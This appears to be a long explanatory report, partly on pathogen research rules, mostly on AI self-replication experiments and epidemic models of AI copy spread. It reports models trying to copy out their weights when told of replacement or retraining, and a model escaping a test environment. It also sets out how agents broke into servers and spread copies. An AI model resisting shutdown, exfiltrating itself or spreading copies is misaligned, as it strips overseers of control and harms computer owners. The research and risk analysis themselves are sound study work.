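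The most serious problem with Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the reductions, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff moved dangerous material out of a level 3 laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. In each case, that mistake disabled several precautions at once, because the people who received the material had no reason to use sealed cabinets, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

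Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is rough, since it applies an average accident rate to unusually well-protected laboratories. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later assessed the risk for the US government. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Even the low end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure, although his is for one laboratory rather than the whole country.

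A government can act without deciding which expert is right. Suppose it gives Fouchier's estimate a 90% chance of being correct and Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate a 10% chance. The combined risk is still about a tenth of the higher estimate, or 0.001% to 0.01% per laboratory-year, because Fouchier's estimate adds almost nothing. The government could ignore the higher estimate only if it were nearly certain that estimate was wrong. Pessimistic estimates therefore have a lot of influence, so they need at least as much scrutiny as optimistic ones.

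More calculation might not have ended the dispute. In *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), Rozell observes that the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier set aside the CDC accidents because they had not happened in a laboratory like his, while his critics thought they were evidence that safety procedures fail in general. Rozell recommends inherent safety, a chemical engineering principle of removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. For example, staff in one of the CDC accidents could have used a harmless strain of anthrax.

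People who disagree about the risk by a factor of millions can still agree to use a safer experiment that answers the same question. Kawaoka accepted that weaker viruses, or experiments that take abilities away from a virus, could replace some of the work. An international group of experts made choosing safer alternatives a general duty in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024). One example is the pseudotype, a particle that carries the surface protein of a dangerous virus but lacks the genes to keep multiplying. Researchers can use it to study how the virus enters cells and how antibodies block it. But the group warns that results sometimes need checking in the real virus, and that many viruses have no adequate substitute.

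### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

The funding pause ended in December 2017, and a federal panel began to weigh the risks and benefits of proposals likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. It saw only a handful of projects in its first years, because researchers and funding staff first had to decide that a project met the definition. NIH told Congress in 2021 that it had not referred a project on modified bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. (NIH added that the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.)

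In May 2024 the government published a policy that would have covered more pathogens and given institutions more duties. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

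The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. In it, the United States Government (2026) ends federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes are:

- a more harmful microbe
- one that defeats immunity or vaccines
- one that resists treatment or evades detection
- one that is more stable or spreads more easily
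- one that infects different hosts or tissues
- a host population that is easier to infect
- an extinct microbe brought back

Earlier rules relied on lists of named pathogens, whereas this one covers any biological agent. An independent board must review research that might produce one of the outcomes before an agency can fund it. Researchers who get such a result unexpectedly have to stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize or report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern, a check that the 2017 system lacked.

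The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the review system are in place. NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from recombinant DNA to all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, and to reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Laboratories would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures.

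### Vaccines that spread by themselves

Containment rules assume that a dangerous organism should stay in the laboratory, but researchers would release a self-spreading vaccine on purpose. The vaccine is a live virus meant to pass from animal to animal and immunize each one. Supporters hope to use it against diseases that people catch from wildlife, such as Lassa fever, because nobody can inject a whole population of wild rats.

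Spanish researchers tried a self-spreading vaccine in 1999 on Isla del Aire, a small island off Menorca. They had altered a weakened rabbit virus to protect against two rabbit diseases. They injected about half of the rabbits they caught, and a month later more than half of the uninjected rabbits they tested had antibodies.

The biologists Scott Nuismer and James Bull argued in 2020 that designers could limit the danger of a self-spreading vaccine by making it spread only weakly. When the reproduction number *R* is below 1, one injection immunizes an average of 1/(1 − *R*) animals in total, or five animals if *R* is 0.8. The chain of transmission dies out, which leaves the virus little time to evolve. A mutant that lost the added vaccine gene would be the carrier virus again, and designers could choose a carrier that was already common and harmless in the target species.

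Filippa Lentzos and colleagues replied in *Science* in 2022 that virologists had long considered modified viruses too genetically unstable to spread safely outside containment, and that the new projects were eroding this norm. Such a virus could also cross borders into countries that had never agreed to it. Weak transmission is a safeguard, but it is the property evolution is most likely to undo. If a mutation raised *R* from 0.8 to 1.2, the chain of infections would grow instead of dying out, and that mutant would leave the most descendants.

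The oral polio vaccine provides evidence for both sides. It contains a weakened live virus that sometimes spreads from vaccinated children to others and protects them too. The vaccine has helped eliminate polio from most of the world. But where few children are vaccinated, the virus has circulated long enough to regain its ability to paralyze, and in recent years these vaccine-derived strains have paralyzed more children than wild polio has. Health agencies could accept that risk because polio was already paralyzing many children and because they could vaccinate against the new strains. A virus spreading among wild rats would be much harder to track and, like an open-weight model, could not be recalled.

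### What the rules missed and what they cost

Containment has worked fairly well for known pathogens. US laboratories reported 11 staff infections with dangerous agents from 2004 to 2010. None was fatal or spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. The record elsewhere is worse. In 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one before health officials stopped it by isolating patients and their contacts.

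Deciding which experiments need extra rules has gone less well. The term "gain of function" also covers harmless work, such as making a vaccine strain grow faster, and Rozell notes that viruses such as influenza acquire new abilities by mutation in ordinary experiments. The 2026 policy counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but doesn't set a numerical threshold. In the article that Huxiu republished, Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter rules for over a decade, warns that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general.

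Researchers who police themselves know their own experiments best, but they also gain publications and grants from them, while the public bears most of the risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists group therefore wants others to help judge the experiments. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist applying for the grant still makes the first assessment.

Rules attached to funding also miss work that someone else pays for. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined parts of two COVID-19 variants and tested the result in mice without first telling NIH. The university said it had no duty to report the experiment because it had paid for the work itself. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must now report such work whoever pays for it. The United States Government can only encourage other institutions to follow its rules, and acknowledges that a complete ban would need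 new legislation. A former US health official told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that the number of laboratories doing this kind of research has gone up.

Many virologists think the limits do more harm than good. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that the government should invest in safer facilities and training. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argue that only the ferret experiments could prove that H5N1 can spread between mammals. CDC scientists used mutations from those experiments as warning signs, and once sent teams to Cambodia after finding the mutations in local viruses.

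Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that these warnings help, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. The virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so a surveillance team relying on it might have dismissed the virus. Fouchier argued, when estimating the risk, that ferrets are a poor guide to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that if so, the experiments are less useful as well as less dangerous. Casadevall's colleague Michael Imperiale has made the same argument against critics who doubt the experiments' benefits but not their risks.

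The case against the 2025 suspension is stronger, because the suspension stopped work that had little to do with the original concern. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an escaped strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But the disease still kills more than a million people a year, and research to reduce those deaths was among the first to stop.

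## How well can AI systems copy themselves today?

The evidence on how self-replicating AI behaves comes from a handful of experiments since December 2024, all run on computers that the researchers owned, rented or simulated. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the work the researchers did for the AI system in advance.

### Copying with access already granted

In its first experiments, the Fudan University team tested whether an AI system could copy its files to a device it already had access to and get the copy running, but not whether it could break into the device. In December 2024 the team reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five of ten. In March 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, 11 of which copied themselves. One of the 11 used a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights)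 and succeeded in 70% of trials.

Replicating without an owner's help would take more than this. The evaluator METR uses a stricter standard, under which a system must also earn money and use it to get more computing power. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover four abilities: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secure system, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time.

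AISI found that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access. AISI also warned that a model that passed every task might still fail to complete the whole process. Small failure rates add up over a long process, so a model that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time will complete all eight in only 43% of runs.

### Breaking in as well as copying

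Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. In each run, Air and colleagues told an agent on one machine to break into another and install a working model there. The target machine ran a deliberately vulnerable website. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered requests. They carried out more than 1,000 runs. The table gives success rates for the first target, both with and without the runs in which the model refused the task.

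| Model | Weights it installed | Success when it attempted the task | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
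| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because they improved at the copying stage. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight, and the new model answered requests in only two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and got a working model in six. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. The targets were so easy to enter that the test mostly compared how well the models could install software.

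Only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense, because only they installed their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the smallest of them, succeeded most often and matched GPT-5.4's success rate. But the samples are small, so its 16 successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

A copy also has to be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and then set the copy on a new target. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies' weights are identical to the original's, so this decline doesn't mean that copies get worse with each generation. Each hop had a different kind of target, and the software that earlier agents had set up may also have made later hops harder. The model refused 62% of the time on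 the first hop, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. If refusals count as failures, the success rates are 7%, 9% and 1%, which is no longer a steady decline.

These rates apply only to copies that already exist. If each hop gets a single attempt, multiplying the rates gives a chance of roughly one in 900 of an unbroken chain of three, before counting refusals. A real copy could retry after a failure, and better models would have better odds.

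Air and colleagues got an unbroken chain of copies with Qwen3.6-27B. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model once, on the Canadian machine. It copied itself to the American machine, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. One chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

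The researchers made this much easier than it would be in practice. Each website had one simple weakness and none of the defensive software that companies normally use, and breaking into it gave access to the whole machine more readily than usual. The agents also did not have to find their next target. Air and colleagues think that finding poorly secured servers with enough GPUs would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet, but they did not test this. However, they did not train any model or adjust their software for the task, so a determined attacker might do better. Stronger models can also handle harder targets. Air and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used real weaknesses to escape from a test environment, although it did not copy itself.

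In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about an AI running wild than about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. They were questioning one account of the danger rather than the study's results. Criminals are the people who would choose an open-weight model and give it the goal of spreading.

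### A worm on a network of 33 computers

In a project led from the University of Toronto, Guan and colleagues built a worm that had to find its own targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed virtual network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 hosts, or 70% of the network, and installed itself on 20.4, or 62%. (Guan and colleagues give the first share as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.) The longest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations and reached at most seven.

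Because the worm ran its model on captured GPU machines, an attacker would pay nothing for each new infection, and no AI company could cut off its access to the model. But the worm has to find more GPUs to grow. The smaller devices also depended on the GPU machines, so not all of the 20.4 hosts were independent copies.

Earlier evaluators concluded that a model small enough for a single GPU was too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues think small models fail mainly because they know too little, not because they make poor decisions, so they built a harness that supplied relevant facts as the model needed them. In their tests, the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended, because it could read the published security notices. Anyone who tests a small model with a basic harness may therefore badly underestimate it.

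Page (2026) reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts were alarmed. The experiment leaves room for doubt. Guan and colleagues planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so they measured spread among vulnerable computers. A well-maintained network might have far fewer openings. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so defenders would probably find this version more easily than a criminal's.

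Outsiders can't easily check the result because the researchers withheld parts of the method and did not name the model. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes them describing it only as one "that anyone can download off the internet". They are working with the university on a way to give vetted researchers access to the code. A US advisory board at first proposed a similar compromise for the ferret flu experiments, which was to publish the results but restrict access to the methods.

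### Small models on household devices

Few computers have a data-center GPU, but millions of homes have cheap connected devices with weak security. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether such devices could host AI models in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their study for Anthropic consists of several experiments that are easy to confuse when summarizing. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, explains which model did what in each.

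| Question | Hardware | Result | What the researchers simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a mid-sized model run on cheap devices? | 15 real Android TV boxes, about $55 each | Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, ran at 0.39 tokens a second | They divided up the model and installed it themselves |
| Can a small model set up another model on unfamiliar hardware? | Nine types, including a Mac and a machine with a gaming graphics card | Qwen3.5-9B got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of the nine | They tested only the setup, not the whole process |
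| Can a system spread from device to device? | Eight emulated Android devices on cloud computers | GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other | The devices required no password |
| Do notes from earlier attempts help? | Setup test with Qwen3.5-9B | Success rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in the next five | They tested only the setup |

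The real TV boxes therefore never infected each other; only simulated devices did. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman call the spreading test's results an upper bound because of the missing password. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

In the spreading test, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did the work but installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 on each device instead of a copy of itself. This is another way the test falls short of self-replication, since it doesn't show that Llama 3.1 could have continued alone. Stronger models than GLM-5.2 could also complete the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

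On cheap hardware, more capable models run more slowly. At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent that needed 10,000 tokens to install one copy would take about seven hours (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Saxton favored speed, running a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of the TV boxes. The model wrote 13 tokens a second, but when Saxton asked it to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command instead of refusing. A version with four billion parameters needed more memory than the computer had available.

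For these reasons, a replicator of this kind would probably spread slowly. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an estimate of a day or more for each copy. The replicator would also have little computing power. Kimwolf was an ordinary network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. If every 15 devices together ran one copy of a model like Gemma 4, the network would hold about 133,000 copies but have only as much computing power as 40 high-end data-center GPUs. Anyone could rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, but nobody could switch off a network of hijacked devices at a single point.

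Copies could learn from each other without changes to their weights. In the experiment with notes, each new agent received its predecessors' records of what had failed. These records helped, but when Zhou and Freeman let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 for expert advice, its results did not improve, apparently because it didn't know what to ask.

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 on the simplified tests, which don't involve passwords. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Rapid progress is plausible, since the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0% to 13% between one version and the next in Air and colleagues' tests. Progress can also be uneven. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero before GPT-5.4 reached 33%, which nobody could have predicted from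 the earlier scores.

In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the devices were open to anyone. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote. His point about open devices is a good one, because the experiment skipped the break-in, where security measures would matter most. His point about the prompts is weaker, since a criminal would write the same instruction. The experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues did include a break-in, so the remaining question is whether one small model can carry out every step on real household devices.

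### Do AI systems copy themselves without being told to?

Researchers told every system in the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic spreading tests to spread. The Fudan figure of 11 systems out of 32 also comes from prompts that called for replication, so it measures ability, not tendency. To measure tendency, researchers must give a system another task and see whether it copies itself anyway.

Zhang and colleagues did this with their test of an online service under heavy traffic. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate, though the models were allowed to make copies on that cluster. Air and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2024 in which copying would have been an escape. In one, Meinke and colleagues told models they were about to be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to an outside server. In the other, Greenblatt and colleagues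 trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

The contrast with the control condition shows that a tendency to escape can depend almost entirely on the situation, so a model that never tries to copy itself in ordinary tests might still do so under unusual conditions. But the researchers deliberately created the conditions in that experiment, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to December 2025.

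Refusals are evidence that some models tend not to copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused Air and colleagues' task in 56% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10%, while the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 never refused. A model that refuses could break a chain of copies, as the larger Qwen model often did on the third hop. But refusals are not a dependable safeguard, because the same model could refuse or agree depending on how the researchers described the task, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

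### From separate steps to a complete replicator

Researchers have now demonstrated most of the steps that self-replication requires, and have combined several of them, but only under conditions that they controlled.

| Ability | Shown separately | Shown together with other steps | Not yet shown outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hosts | Models could obtain computing power in AISI's tests | The worm of Guan and colleagues found targets on a network of 33 hosts | Finding suitable, poorly secured hosts across the internet |
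| Breaking in | Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment | Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues combined a break-in with copying, on vulnerable targets | Breaking into a well-defended computer and then replicating on it |
| Installing a working copy | 11 of 32 systems did so in Pan and colleagues' tests, with access already granted | An open-weight model broke in and installed itself in up to 33% of attempts | Installing a copy on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test |
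| Making copies of copies | Saved copies of a Qwen model replicated again in 6% to 9% of attempts | An unbroken chain of three hops, and up to seven generations of the worm | A chain that continues after people try to stop it |
| Using household devices | Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 real TV boxes | GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on eight emulated devices | A model that copies itself from one real household device to another |
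| Replicating without instructions | More than half of models did so in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where copying was allowed | Some systems copied themselves when they learned of a planned shutdown, in a scenario built to test this | A spontaneous escape followed by continued spread |

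## Can the mathematics of epidemics describe the spread of AI copies?

Epidemiologists can use a few averages, such as how often an infected person passes on an infection and how long that person stays infectious, to work out whether the infection will spread. The same equations apply to other things that spread from host to host, and researchers were using them for computer viruses in 1991. In principle, researchers could also use them to work out whether a self-replicating AI would spread or die out, but so far nearly all the numbers they would need come from laboratories.

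### The standard model

The standard model divides a population of *N* hosts into three groups: *S* hosts are susceptible, *I* are infected, and *C* have recovered and cannot catch the infection again. (Textbooks usually write *R* for the recovered group, but *R* also stands for the reproduction number.) Two numbers determine how fast hosts move between the groups. The transmission rate, β, is the number of hosts that each infected host would infect per day if all the others were susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, is the share of infected hosts that recover each day, so an infection lasts *D* = 1/γ days on average. The daily changes are:

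- change in *S* = −β*SI*/*N*
- change in *I* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*
- change in *C* = γ*I*

The fraction *S*/*N* appears because contact with a host that is already infected or immune produces no new infection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computers run an unauthorized copy, β is 0.3, and a copy lasts five days on average, so γ is 0.2. On the first day, the copies produce about three new ones (0.3 × 10 × 990/1,000), and owners remove two (0.2 × 10).

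Early in an outbreak almost every host is susceptible, so each infected host infects about β others a day for *D* days. The reproduction number is therefore

*R* = β*D*,

which is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in this example. As hosts become infected or recover, fewer remain susceptible and spread slows. The number of infected hosts grows only while β*S*/*N* is greater than γ, which is the same as saying that *S*/*N* is greater than 1/*R*. An infection therefore cannot grow if the protected share of hosts is at least

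1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 1.5, protecting a third of hosts is enough to keep an outbreak from growing. Measles, with *R* usually estimated at 12 to 18, requires protecting 92% to 94%.

Protecting exactly that share stops growth but does not end the outbreak at once. If *R* is 1.5 and defenders protect 40% of computers, each copy produces 0.9 others on average, and each new introduction leads to about ten copies before the chain ends. If they protect half, each introduction leads to about four. If they protect none, the epidemic still ends before it reaches every computer, after infecting about 58% of them.

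### What the quantities mean for computers

| Quantity | Meaning for self-replicating AI |
|---|---|
| Population (*N*) | Computers that copies can reach and that have enough hardware to run one |
| Transmission rate (β) | Suitable computers that a copy tries each day, multiplied by its success rate |
| Duration (*D*) | Time until someone removes the copy, turns off the computer or disconnects it |
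| Recovered hosts (*C*) | Computers whose owners have removed the copy and fixed the weakness that let it in |
| Protected share | Computers without any weakness that the AI can exploit |

The recovered group fits computers least well. People who recover from measles are immune for life, but a computer gains no immunity when its owner deletes a copy, and an AI that can work out new approaches may return through a different weakness. In the model that Wu and colleagues use for unsafe behavior among agents, a reset session can become susceptible again. If every host returns to the susceptible group, the infection persists and settles at a level where a share 1 − 1/*R* of hosts is infected at any time.

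*AgentWorm* (2026), which models a malicious prompt passing between AI agents, illustrates how much the duration of infection matters. With the most resistant AI model tested, the prompt took hold in 40% of contacts, so at five contacts per cycle, each infected agent infects two others every cycle. With infectiousness held at that level, if operators clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, *R* is about 21 and the infection settles at 95% of agents. If they clean half, *R* is about 1.6 and the infection settles at 37%. To end the infection, they would have to clean more than two-thirds of infected agents each cycle.

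A single transmission rate also hides differences between hosts, such as those between the GPU machines and the smaller devices in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment. Epidemiologists handle such differences with a next-generation matrix, a table of the average number of hosts of each type that one infected host of each type infects. *R* is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply each generation once the mix of infected host types has settled.

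In an invented example, each infected GPU machine infects 0.4 other GPU machines and 3 small devices, while each infected small device infects 0.1 GPU machines and 0.3 other small devices. *R* is then 0.9, so the outbreak dies out even though each infected GPU machine causes 3.4 infections. Most of those infections are in small devices, which rarely pass the infection back to a GPU machine. Wassenaar and Blaser similarly described computers with less common operating systems as usually "dead-end hosts" for viruses written for Windows.

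### Uneven networks

The standard model assumes that an infected host is equally likely to reach any other. That was true of Guan and colleagues' test network, where every machine could reach every other, but it is not true of most networks. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted an epidemic model to computer viruses by placing it on a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow from one computer to another meant that the first could infect the second, though not necessarily the reverse. They too found a critical infection rate below which a virus could not spread widely, so even an imperfect defense could work well. Cadotte (2026) makes the related point in *Evolutionary AI Control* that containment depends on how quickly people respond compared with the rate of new infection.

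Ten years later, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani reached a more worrying result for very uneven networks. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which infected hosts recover. In their model, an infection persists if λ exceeds

(average number of links per host) ÷ (average of the squared number of links).

Suppose each of 1,000 computers has four links. The epidemic threshold is the average number of links divided by the average squared number of links, which here is 4/16, or 0.25. Now suppose 990 of the computers have two links each and the other ten, the hubs, have 200 each. The average is still about four, but the average square rises from 16 to about 404, and the threshold falls to about 0.01. Half of all links now lead to a hub, so the infection soon reaches one and spreads from there to many other computers.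 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have far more links than most hosts. As such a network grows without limit, the average square does too, and the threshold shrinks to zero, so even a barely infectious virus would persist.

Robert May and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that a finite network, like every real one, keeps a threshold above zero. A hub cannot have more links than there are other computers, so the average squared number of links has a limit. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also analyzed finite networks in 2002. The threshold can still be very low, as in the example, but an infection just above it may persist in only a tiny fraction of hosts, which is a much smaller problem than an epidemic.

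The result also assumes that links stay the same. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) studies takeovers on networks whose links change, which more closely resemble those of AI agents that discover new tools as they work.

Hubs may matter less for a self-replicating AI than for an email virus, which can send itself to a whole address book at once. Air and colleagues recorded 30 to 60 minutes per replication. At that rate, a single agent on a hub with 200 links would need four to eight days to try them one by one, though a powerful hub could run several agents in parallel.

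The closest experimental evidence comes from prompts that spread between AI agents, not from AI systems that copy themselves. In the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three agents that infected the most others (19, 16 and 12) each had the most agents reading their files in that run. But in 36 smaller simulations, with at most 12 agents each, network structure was almost uncorrelated with how far the prompt spread. Networks that small may not be uneven enough to show the effect.

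### How many targets must a copy try?

For a self-replicating AI, *R* is the number of targets a copy tries during its lifetime multiplied by its chance of success on each. *R* exceeds 1 only if the number of targets is greater than 1 divided by the success rate. The table applies this to the rates Air and colleagues measured, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Targets needed for *R* to reach 1 | *R* if each copy tries five targets |
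|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen's weights | 1.2 | 4.05 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 3 | 1.65 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, on the third hop | 17 | 0.30 |

To produce more than one new copy on average, a copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts must try more than three targets, and one that succeeds in 6% must try about 17. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.6-27B's success rate to 27%, so its copies would need to try about four. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy must survive for more than three hours at the 33% rate and about 17 hours at the 6% rate. These conditions seem easy to meet.

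However, each "target" in these tests was a vulnerable computer with the right hardware, and the researchers had pointed it out to the agent. If only one in 100 of the computers that a copy finds is vulnerable and has the right hardware, the copy must examine more than 300 computers instead of three to replicate once, on average, or about 1,700 instead of 17. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it probably affects *R* more than the difference between 33% and 6% does.

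According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade Research's public simulator uses the measured success rates and replication times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. It gives 13,000 copies of Claude Opus after 12 hours, which implies that the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. The researchers call the 13,000 figure an upper limit. It is also unrealistic because the copies would run Qwen's weights, so Opus's success rate would apply only to the first generation.

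### Estimating R from the worm experiment

Researchers can also work backward from an outbreak to *R*. The worm that Guan and colleagues released from one machine installed itself on about 20 others over about five generations. If every generation were *R* times as large as the one before, then

*R* + *R*² + *R*³ + *R*⁴ + *R*⁵ = 20,

which gives an *R* of about 1.5. At that value, protecting a third of the network, or 11 of its 33 hosts, would have stopped the worm from growing.

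This calculation understates *R* because, by the last generation, many of the machines a copy might have infected already had the worm. If each generation's growth is instead proportional to the share of hosts still uninfected, reaching 20 hosts requires an *R* of about 1.75, and the share of hosts to protect rises to 43%.

Epidemiologists estimate *R* from the early part of an outbreak, when most hosts are still susceptible. Averaging over all the infected machines would be a mistake, because the result is just below 1 for any outbreak that starts from one host, however fast it spread at first. Every infection except the first has exactly one source, so 21 infected machines caused 20 infections, an average of 0.95.

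Other features of the experiment made *R* higher than it would be elsewhere. Every host had a weakness, nobody removed copies, and the researchers supplied computing power from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The number of infected hosts rose in a roughly straight line at first, whereas the standard epidemic model predicts accelerating growth while hosts are plentiful. Copies may have competed for the shared GPUs or duplicated attacks on the same targets. An *R* of 1.5 is therefore a rough summary of one experiment and may not apply to other networks.

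The speed of an outbreak does not determine *R* either. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on household devices might take days to double in number. Suppose it takes three days. If the generation time is one day, *R* is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and protecting 21% of devices would stop growth. If the generation time is three days, *R* is 2, and defenders would have to protect half of devices.

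### Many introductions die out by chance

*AgentWorm* states that any *R* above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. This is wrong when only a few hosts are infected, because *R* is an average. The first copy may land on a computer that its owner turns off an hour later, which would end the outbreak.

Let *q* be the probability that a chain starting from one copy eventually dies out. If that copy produces *n* others, the chain dies out only if all *n* of their chains do, which has probability *qⁿ*. So *q* must equal the average of *qⁿ* over all the values that *n* might take. If every copy has the same chance of spreading and only luck differs, the average works out to

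*q* = e^(−*R*(1 − *q*)).

This equation always has the solution *q* = 1. When *R* is above 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the probability that a single introduction dies out. For an *R* of 1.5, that probability is 0.42.

Extinction is more likely if a few hosts cause most infections. The smaller the dispersion parameter, *k*, the more uneven the spread. The equation becomes

*q* = (1 + *R*(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*).

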